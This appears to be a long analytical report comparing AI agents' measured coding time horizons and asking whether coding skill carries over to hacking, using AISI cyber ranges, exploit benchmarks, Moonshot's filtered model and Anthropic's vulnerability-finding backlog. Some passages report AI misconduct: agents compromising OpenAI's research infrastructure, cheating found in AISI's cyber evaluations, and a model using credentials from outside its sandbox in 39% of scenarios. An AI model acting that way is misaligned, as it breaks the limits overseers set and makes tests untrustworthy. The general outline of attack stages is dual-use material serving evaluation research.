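METR's instructions are complete, but a researcher may type one line and assume that the agent knows the rest. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) removed details of the goal, constraints, inputs or context from well-specified tasks in three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. They ran agents on the altered tasks to find out which omissions mattered, and let the agents question a simulated user. Models varied widely in how well they recovered. Some asked poor questions, asked too many or misunderstood the answers.

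Anthropic's usage data give a rough idea of how much such corrections help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company analysed a million chats with Claude and a million requests sent to it by other software, all from November 2025. For the automated requests, the success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a human about 3.5 hours. In chat, where users can correct the model as it goes, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50% only on tasks of around 19 hours.

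That is more than a fivefold difference, although people probably use the two for different things, and Claude itself judged the results. The difference suggests that OpenAI's count of unaided successes is a stricter test than employees normally face, because an employee who asks a colleague one question and then finishes the job has not failed.

Some tasks are impossible as set, and some fail because a tool breaks. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for this, and Naam found that different assumptions changed the conclusions little. METR's formula supports the same conclusion. With the illustrative values used earlier, an agent with a 35-hour horizon should complete about 92% of three-hour tasks. For that rate to fall to 46%, half the tasks would have to be impossible for any agent to complete. That share seems far too high, given that agents complete over 70% of some kinds of work, unless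 the impossible tasks are concentrated in the other kinds.

Even so, unclear requests and broken tools fit the pattern of failures well, because they can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a long one. Anthropic's automated requests show the same pattern, with success falling only from about 60% on tasks under an hour to 45% on tasks over five hours. With a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours, METR's curve would predict 88% success on a half-hour task.

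In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions, so teams had to reorganise their work. This may have lowered success rates for a while and made progress between June and October look slower than it was.

### Insiders' hours and the choice of tasks

If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, a three-hour task at OpenAI could take far longer for one of METR's contractors, who were new to the code. With the tenfold expert advantage mentioned earlier, the contractor would need 30 hours. An agent with a 35-hour horizon would succeed at such a task 54% of the time, close to the 46% that OpenAI found. At 80% success, a tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three to four times.

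Only this explanation could close most of the 50% gap by itself, but it depends on an unconfirmed assumption about whose working time OpenAI's task groups reflect. OpenAI grouped its tasks by how long "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates were for an ordinary skilled programmer, this explanation would account for much less of the gap. METR's hours are uncertain too, though *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argued in 2025 that its forecast would hold even if those hours were wrong by a factor of ten.

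Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. They may keep the hardest work for themselves, which makes the agents look better. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote, for instance, was high-level planning. But researchers may also do a task themselves when that is quicker than describing it, which removes easy successes from the count. They can also give agents tasks that will probably fail, because they lose little if some agents produce nothing while many others are running. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers at times ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

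Only a random sample of all the work at OpenAI, including what people currently keep for themselves, would show which of these effects is larger.

The effects of these causes multiply. If unclear requests shortened the horizon by a factor of 2, the use of insiders' hours by 5 and broken tools by 1.5, together they would shorten it by a factor of 15. That is enough to account for the gap at 50% without any error in METR's measurements. These factors are invented for illustration, but none is extreme. So the gap doesn't establish Naam's claim that METR's charts are wrong.

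### Agents beside the employees who know the system

If familiarity explains most of the gap, both figures can be correct. A task that an agent has an even chance of completing would take a capable newcomer about a week but an insider only a morning. METR's figure is then the better guide for someone hiring a freelancer to write a self-contained program. OpenAI's figure is more relevant for comparing AI with senior engineers working on systems they helped to build, and by that measure AI is much further behind.

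In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An unaided success rate of 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks is compatible with that claim only because the definition allows for human direction.

These figures, like METR's horizons, come without a human success rate, so the agents' 46% could be up against 95% or 70%.

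The researchers think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said all of its main ideas came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

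In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. But the poll was about usefulness as an assistant, and a mid-career engineer is not one of the world's best programmers. An assistant that answers immediately, at any hour, and in 16 copies at once can be more useful than a better programmer.

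OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, then each person gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents as without. Developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about a much simpler question, so this estimate deserves little weight.

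TechRadar points out that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If an AI classifier misses such a mistake, it counts the task as a success, which inflates the success rate. The company may not find out until something fails weeks later.

### Counting AI-written code

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. Shares like this measure how much people use AI, though they are often cited as a sign of how good it has become at programming. Suppose an agent fails at three out of four tasks on its own, and a researcher corrects it each time until the code works. The agent has then written 100% of the code, but its unaided success rate is 25%.

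The share of code written by AI also counts a line of routine set-up the same as a line that determines a system's speed. It leaves out versions that reviewers rejected and the decision about what to build. A company could raise its share by accepting worse code.

The volume of code is a slightly more informative measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before and standard economic models apply. Kwa presents this as a personal view that others at METR disagree with.

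The condition about quality matters a great deal. Suppose engineers spend half the day writing code and the other half planning, reviewing and running experiments. If AI makes them eight times as fast at writing code and they still divide the day the same way, they merge eight times as much code. But if every project still needs the same hours of planning and review, they finish no more projects, and each project just has eight times as much code. People would be unlikely to write that much extra code without some benefit, so the true gain is probably well above zero, but we can't tell how large it is from the line count.

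### METR inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure the progress itself by studying internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, the material available to METR included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

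METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

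METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

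METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Google, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although it was assessing itself and had different models.

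Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

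Even a solid doubling would not show how AI compares with Anthropic's best engineers. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

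Outsiders cannot check most of this and have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

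Companies don't necessarily hold back evidence to make their AI look stronger. METR also compared a public risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

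## Tests of whether coding skill carries over to hacking

OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers give them, but its models have done far better in recent hacking tests. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had hardened the network against attack and had not deliberately left a way through it.

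A high hacking score could come from programming skill or from security knowledge that most programmers never need. Developers train models on security material as well as ordinary code, so this result isn't clear evidence that AI can program at the highest level.

### The stages of an attack

An attack on software has roughly four stages, and they draw on ordinary programming skill to very different degrees.

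1. Understanding the code. This is the stage closest to ordinary programming, except that the attacker often has only the compiled program. Reading that form, called reverse engineering, is a specialist skill.
2. Finding a flaw. Experience of debugging helps, but a programmer usually starts from a complaint that something is broken. An attacker has no complaint to start from and has to imagine uses that nobody planned for.
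3. Proving that someone could exploit the flaw. Many bugs merely crash a program. Writing an exploit that gains something from one requires exact knowledge of how programs handle memory or permissions. People who write operating systems have much of this knowledge, while people who build websites can usually manage without it.
4. Moving through a network undetected. The attacker goes from one computer to the next without setting off alarms. This depends mostly on accounts, permissions and configuration, which are the daily work of system administrators. Programming helps with building tools, but coding benchmarks don't test whether anyone notices the agent at work.

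Most hacking tests cover only one or two of these stages.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a secret text, called the flag. Scoring is easy because the agent either submits the right text or doesn't. AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists their topics as reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and exploitation. The tasks mainly test the first three stages.

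Digital Today reports that in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest tier and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI said a human security expert could spend about 12 hours on it, roughly 70 times as long. Human baselines are rare in this field, and this one covers a single task on which the model did well. The best reverse engineers may also be much faster than the competent expert used for comparison.

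*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes capture-the-flag tasks as too simple and unrealistic for evaluating advanced AI, with little of the monitoring that real defenders use. The agent also knows there must be a way in, because there is a flag to find. Someone examining real software doesn't know whether a given file contains a flaw, and may spend weeks on code that has none.

Cheating is another problem. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that gets the flag by breaking the software that runs the test has shown some ability to hack, though not the ability the designers wanted to measure. Models also differ in how readily they go beyond the limits set for them. Anthropic tested this with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the agent. According to Help Net Security's *Claude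 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. If a test allows such shortcuts, part of the difference between two models' scores may reflect how readily they take them.

Live contests would avoid some of these problems and be the closest equivalent of the AtCoder finals, but there is much less evidence from them. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* describes how a security researcher used the company's AI tool in a 2025 capture-the-flag contest on industrial control systems, organised by the security company Dragos. The result is some evidence that AI can help a human hacker, although the account comes from the tool's maker. It can't show how an AI working alone would rank against the best human hackers, because a person and an AI produced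 it together.

### Time horizons for hacking

AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking tasks, as METR does for software, and it has quickly raised its estimate of how fast they grow. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizons for 50% and 80% success were both doubling every eight months. Three months later, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's earlier trends.

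AISI notes that its latest estimates are close to METR's for software engineering, which AISI describes as related to hacking but broader. METR's estimates imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. We would expect similar growth rates if coding skill carried over to hacking, but also if both depended on something else, such as better reasoning or an ability to keep working on a problem for longer.

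The February estimate also depends on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In AISI's latest and hardest test, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how capable the models appear and how fast the best ones seem to improve. The published horizons therefore probably understate what a determined user could achieve, and the agreement with METR's growth rate could be partly a coincidence resulting from AISI's choice of limit.

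### Benchmarks built on real vulnerabilities

Other benchmarks use known flaws in real software. As with SWE-bench, the designers can take a version of a program from before the flaw was fixed. In some benchmarks, the agent has to find the flaw, which tests the first two stages. In others, the agent is told what the flaw is and has to write a working exploit, which tests the third.

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it had no public exploit benchmark hard enough for the model, so it had the model search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. Anthropic later described two harder academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and an updated version of its own SCONE-bench. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* gives OpenAI's results, which come from versions without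 the safeguards in customers' versions. The Decoder gives Anthropic's results.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 69% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | The Indian Express |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | The Indian Express |

The benchmark went from new to solved within a few months, so it can no longer distinguish the strongest models. A perfect score on it also doesn't show that a model can exploit anything. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a private suite called FrontierCyber with 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model solved 86 of them (38%), but none at the highest difficulty level, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226.

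Contamination is a particular concern here because security researchers publish detailed explanations of the flaws they find. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, but the newer ones may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI's own test is a better check on progress because it used vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge ended in April. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on those too, so memory can't explain the whole improvement.

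Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark tests whether models can find 1,829 published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Opus 5.5 missed about 340 flaws, nearly twice the roughly 190 that Mythos 5.2 missed. The benchmark includes only flaws that a person or program had already found, so it does not test whether a model can find flaws that everyone else has missed. It also does not show how many false alarms a model would raise in sound code.

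Results for Mythos 5.2 also indicate what Fable 5.2 could do without its safeguards. Fable is the more restricted of the two versions described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable blocks a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a hacking score for the public version of Fable would partly measure the safeguards and Opus 4.8.

The evidence on OpenAI's newest model is mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes that Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while AISI placed the new model among the best at hacking. Mowshowitz thinks the tests together show a moderate gain.

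### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent can attack safely. It tests whether an agent can carry out a whole attack, solving each problem to reach the next. AISI says experts build its ranges by arranging computers, services and vulnerabilities in a chain.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company network. In spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had already described the model's progress on multi-step attacks as significant, but reported only continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks.

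The newest range, Zero Energy, is much closer to a well-run company network. AISI built it over five months with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range has separate corporate, management and research areas, a special workstation for administrators, and automatic protection on its computers. The agents began with a connection to the network but no login or internet access. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research area.

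In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated technical problem cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in twenty, so the result is strong evidence of high reliability, though only on this one network.

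The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a median run of 15.4 hours that cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, probably from the model's fastest run. At $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a specialist's time. But a fair comparison with the best human hackers would require a team of them to attack the same network from the same starting point.

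The models' methods are more relevant to coding skill than their success rate. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, combine what they learned on different systems, and build or repair their own tools. Good programmers do the same when they trace a difficult bug. The models also needed specialist knowledge of operating systems, network protocols and cryptography that ordinary programming seldom requires.

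OpenAI rates both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means it expects each to meet at least one of two conditions. The first is finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a good laboratory test of the second condition, with some important exceptions.

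### What the ranges leave out

The Zero Energy network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI system to investigate alarms and shut the attacker out, so it barely tested whether the models could remain undetected, which is the part of an attack least like programming. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. FrontierCyber includes some tasks on avoiding detection, but prepared tasks are a poor substitute for a person who notices something odd and changes the defences in response.

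AISI also made a set-up error that helped the models by giving them access to internal systems they were supposed to reach only by breaking in first. The next version will test one starting point outside the network and one inside. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

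The simulated network also differed from real ones in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Real networks are larger and more confusing, but their forgotten old machines and careless people help attackers. According to Haigh, the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, and it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

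AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. That is reasonable for the models' ability to solve technical problems on an undefended network, but they might do worse against a defended one, where an alarm in the first hour could end a 15-hour attack.

### Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview

The success of general-purpose models in these tests suggests that hacking skill can develop from other abilities. In 2026, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's security skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It later said that any security skill in Claude Sonnet 5, which it had not optimised for security, probably came from the model's general abilities.

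Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics criticised Anthropic's dramatic announcement by pointing to GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is also some evidence that coding skill carries over to hacking. If a rival's general-purpose model reaches the same level within weeks, the cause is more likely to be progress the companies have in common than secret security training at one of them.

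That argument has a weakness, because several companies could have added security training at the same time. Moonshot's account of its filtering, described below, shows that at least one developer had such material available for training its models. Even without targeted training, a model's training data includes public explanations of thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic knows far more than outsiders about Mythos Preview's training data, but it has not shown how the model would have turned out with a different mixture.

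Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is significantly less capable than Mythos 5 at hacking. This doesn't settle whether coding skill carries over to hacking, because the gap could reflect a difference in general ability or more security training for Mythos 5. Anthropic also attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to three causes together, only one of which is coding.

### How closely coding and hacking scores move together

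If coding skill carries over, models that code better should usually hack better. NIST, the US standards agency, published scores for seven models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on several benchmarks. Those scores give a correlation of 0.88 between SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and CVE-Bench, a test based on real vulnerabilities. The correlation between SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, is 0.74. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they show no such relationship.

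Both correlations are high, but they come from only seven models. The 95% confidence interval for the higher one runs from about 0.37 to 0.98. The lower one, with Cybench, drops to 0.45 without the model that scored lowest on all three tests.

NIST also published scores on OTIS-AIME, a set of school math contest problems. These scores are a useful comparison because solving such problems probably doesn't teach hacking. They have a correlation of 0.78 with Cybench scores, slightly higher than the coding scores do, but only 0.52 with CVE-Bench scores. So the link between coding and Cybench could be entirely due to some models being better at everything, while the link between coding and CVE-Bench may reflect something specific to software.

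Comparisons between newer models have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and scored about 20 points higher on the coding suite Terminal-Bench 4.0. But it also scored higher at operating a computer (72.6% against 65.7%) and on AutomationBench (41.4% against 18.1%). Because all of these scores rose together, we can't tell from them whether better coding caused the better hacking.

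Opus 4.8 scored within about five points of Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, but it scored 40% to Mythos 5's 78% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. Perhaps writing exploits takes a little extra ability that an easier coding test doesn't reveal, or perhaps the two models had different security training. Either way, a good coding score is a poor predictor of how well a model can write exploits.

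Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a similar case. It came within two points of the best models on the Ruby on Rails tasks mentioned earlier, but The Decoder reports that it lagged far behind leading American models at exploiting flaws. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder considers the hacking results consistent with this. Fable's safeguards block the riskiest security requests, so its outputs would include much good code and few exploits. If the accusation is true, K3 would be evidence that a model can acquire more of another model's coding skill than of its hacking skill. But the accusation remains unproven, and the Rails tasks were easy.

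### Moonshot's filtered model

The most direct evidence so far comes from Moonshot. When it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, it removed security material from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding skills. Moonshot was about to release the model's weights and didn't want to give everyone a better hacking tool than already existed. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives 33% for K3.

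The unfiltered version therefore scored 57.5 points higher than the predecessor, and the filtered version kept 48 of those points, or 83%. If hacking skill came mainly from security material, removing it should have brought the score much closer to 33%. This is good evidence that a model can become far better at hacking through other kinds of training.

The effect of the filtering looks larger in the failure rate, however, which doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. A model can lose substantial ability and still score near the top of a scale, and the two versions might have been further apart on a harder test.

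This result could overstate or understate how much coding skill carries over to hacking. No filter catches everything, so the 81% may include some skill learned from security material that remained. The filter may also have removed useful lessons about ordinary programming, in which case part of the 9.5-point loss came from weaker coding. Readers could check for this second error if Moonshot published coding scores for both versions.

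Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of security material. Even with a perfect filter, it couldn't show whether better coding caused the 48-point gain, because both versions had the same coding material. K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor in many ways besides its coding, and better reasoning, the ability to work on a task for longer or more skilful use of tools could each have produced much of the gain.

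### An experiment that would isolate coding skill

A researcher could isolate the effect by training several copies of one model from the beginning, with the same design and the same amount of computing. All of them would learn from text without security material. One copy, B, would get a basic amount of coding practice. Another, C, would get much more, and a third, M, would get the same extra amount of mathematics instead. If H is a copy's score on hacking tests, then

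- H(C) − H(B) is the gain in hacking from extra coding practice, and
- H(C) − H(M) is how much more coding helps than an equal amount of other hard reasoning.

Suppose B scored 30%, M 50% and C 55%. Extra coding practice would have added 25 points, but mathematics practice alone would have added 20, so most of the benefit would come from better general reasoning. If M scored only 32%, most of the benefit would be specific to coding.

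Adding a fourth copy, with the same coding practice as C plus security material, would repeat Moonshot's comparison. Each version would need several training runs, because chance makes otherwise identical models differ. The tests should use vulnerabilities discovered after training ended. They should also score each stage of an attack separately, because coding practice might help a great deal with understanding a program but hardly at all with staying hidden in a network.

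Giving every copy the same small amount of security training afterwards would also be useful. Coding practice could leave a model unable to hack but quick to learn, which the scores before that training wouldn't reveal. This is worth checking because AISI's study of biological models found that filtering the training data was effective and selective, but that the protection would not necessarily survive further training.

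Such an experiment is expensive with a model as large as K3.1 Pro. Small models would cost much less, but they may be too weak to attempt the harder stages. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as security material. Much ordinary programming consists of fixing errors that an attacker could have used, and an explanation of how to repair a memory fault also shows where such faults occur. A filter strict enough to remove every lesson in hacking would therefore also remove part of what makes someone a good programmer.

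## Vulnerabilities found and attacks carried out with AI

Cyber ranges and prepared exercises test models on targets built for the purpose. In real software, AI has already helped people find vulnerabilities faster. Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. There are still few well-documented attacks in which an AI did most of the work.

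### How much of the surge comes from AI

Public totals usually count CVE numbers, the standard identifiers that authorised organisations assign to vulnerabilities. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November, and the website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for 2025. Fixes at some large companies have risen much more steeply. Microsoft's October update fixed 1,411 flaws, more than all its 2025 updates combined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026). NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for the desktop version of its Chrome browser between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025.

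Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, but few vulnerability records mention it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 1,061 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 that people credited AI with finding. That is only about 3% of the roughly 35,000 new vulnerabilities that Garrity's other figures imply for those months. Bressers could still be right, because finders don't have to name their tools and much of the searching happens inside companies. Google staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update in July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Microsoft runs a system in which several AI models search its code and pass what they find to engineers.

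Part of the rise comes from changes in how flaws are recorded. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) notes that VulnCheck issued 3,119% more identifiers than a year earlier as it worked through a backlog of unnumbered flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, adds that more organisations may now issue identifiers. But these changes are unlikely to explain the acceleration since June. The industry forum FIRST had already allowed for the backlog when it forecast about 66,000 CVEs for the year, and the count had exceeded that forecast by half with six weeks to go.

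### From a crash to an installed fix

One of the flaws Claude found was in NSS, a library that Firefox uses to set up encrypted connections. Two computers opening such a connection can exchange a list of optional features, called extensions. NSS had reserved memory for 22 extensions, but there were 23, so a full list overran that memory. Attackers can sometimes use an overrun like this to take control of a program.

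1. A model reads the code, suspects that something could go wrong at a certain point, and tries inputs that might cause it. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspicion as a candidate.
2. A security researcher reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report.
3. The project's maintainers receive the report privately. The details normally stay secret for 90 days or until a fix is ready.
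4. The maintainers check whether an attacker could really reach the flaw, then write, test and release a repair.
5. Users install the new version. Until they do, they are worse off in one respect, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong.

AI has made finding flaws fast and cheap, but people still do most of the later work, so a backlog builds up there. The best public record of this backlog comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of this work.

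| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. It sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without a firm's review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Maintainers had patched about 12% of what they received.

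Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck gives a much lower figure, 217 fixed, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 entries that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered a finding. The other entries were 4,866 findings reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two figures. The 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix since the report, even if they never replied, while the ledger marks only 217 of these as fixed. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repairs, but it is still small. Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by about 200 between early September and early November, while its count of candidate flaws rose by nearly 12,000.

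Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings, so most of the rise came from Anthropic cleaning up its list. Garrity took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while they waited in the queue. That does happen, and in September he had identified 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. More than a fifth of the ledger turned out to be repeats, and the 37,966 candidates probably contain many more.

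Maintainers have to fix the flaws that AI finds. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* (2026) reports that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. At that rate, a maintainer who handled such flaws one at a time would finish about six in 90 days. In October Anthropic began offering projects a scanner whose reports skip human review. Willing maintainers learn of flaws sooner, but they now have to check the reports themselves. Rushing can also cause new faults. Microsoft's September update, with more than 1,000 fixes, broke other things and required an emergency repair, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026).

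### How the findings compare with those of expert researchers

The best evidence of skill in these records is that AI found flaws experts had missed for years. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Miller, 2026) mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. Both had escaped repeated manual reviews and automated tests. The ledger also includes serious flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and the encryption library OpenSSL, all of which capable people have examined for decades.

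Such examples show only what people missed and the AI found. Nobody keeps a matching list of flaws that a model missed in its search and experts later found. A fair comparison would have both search the same program separately. Suppose the experts find 40 flaws, the model finds 100, and 20 are on both lists. The model has found half of what the experts found, and the experts have found a fifth of what the model found. If the two searches were independent, the program would have about 40 × 100/20 = 200 flaws, so each side would have missed at least half. The true number would probably be higher, since both would tend to find the same easy flaws.

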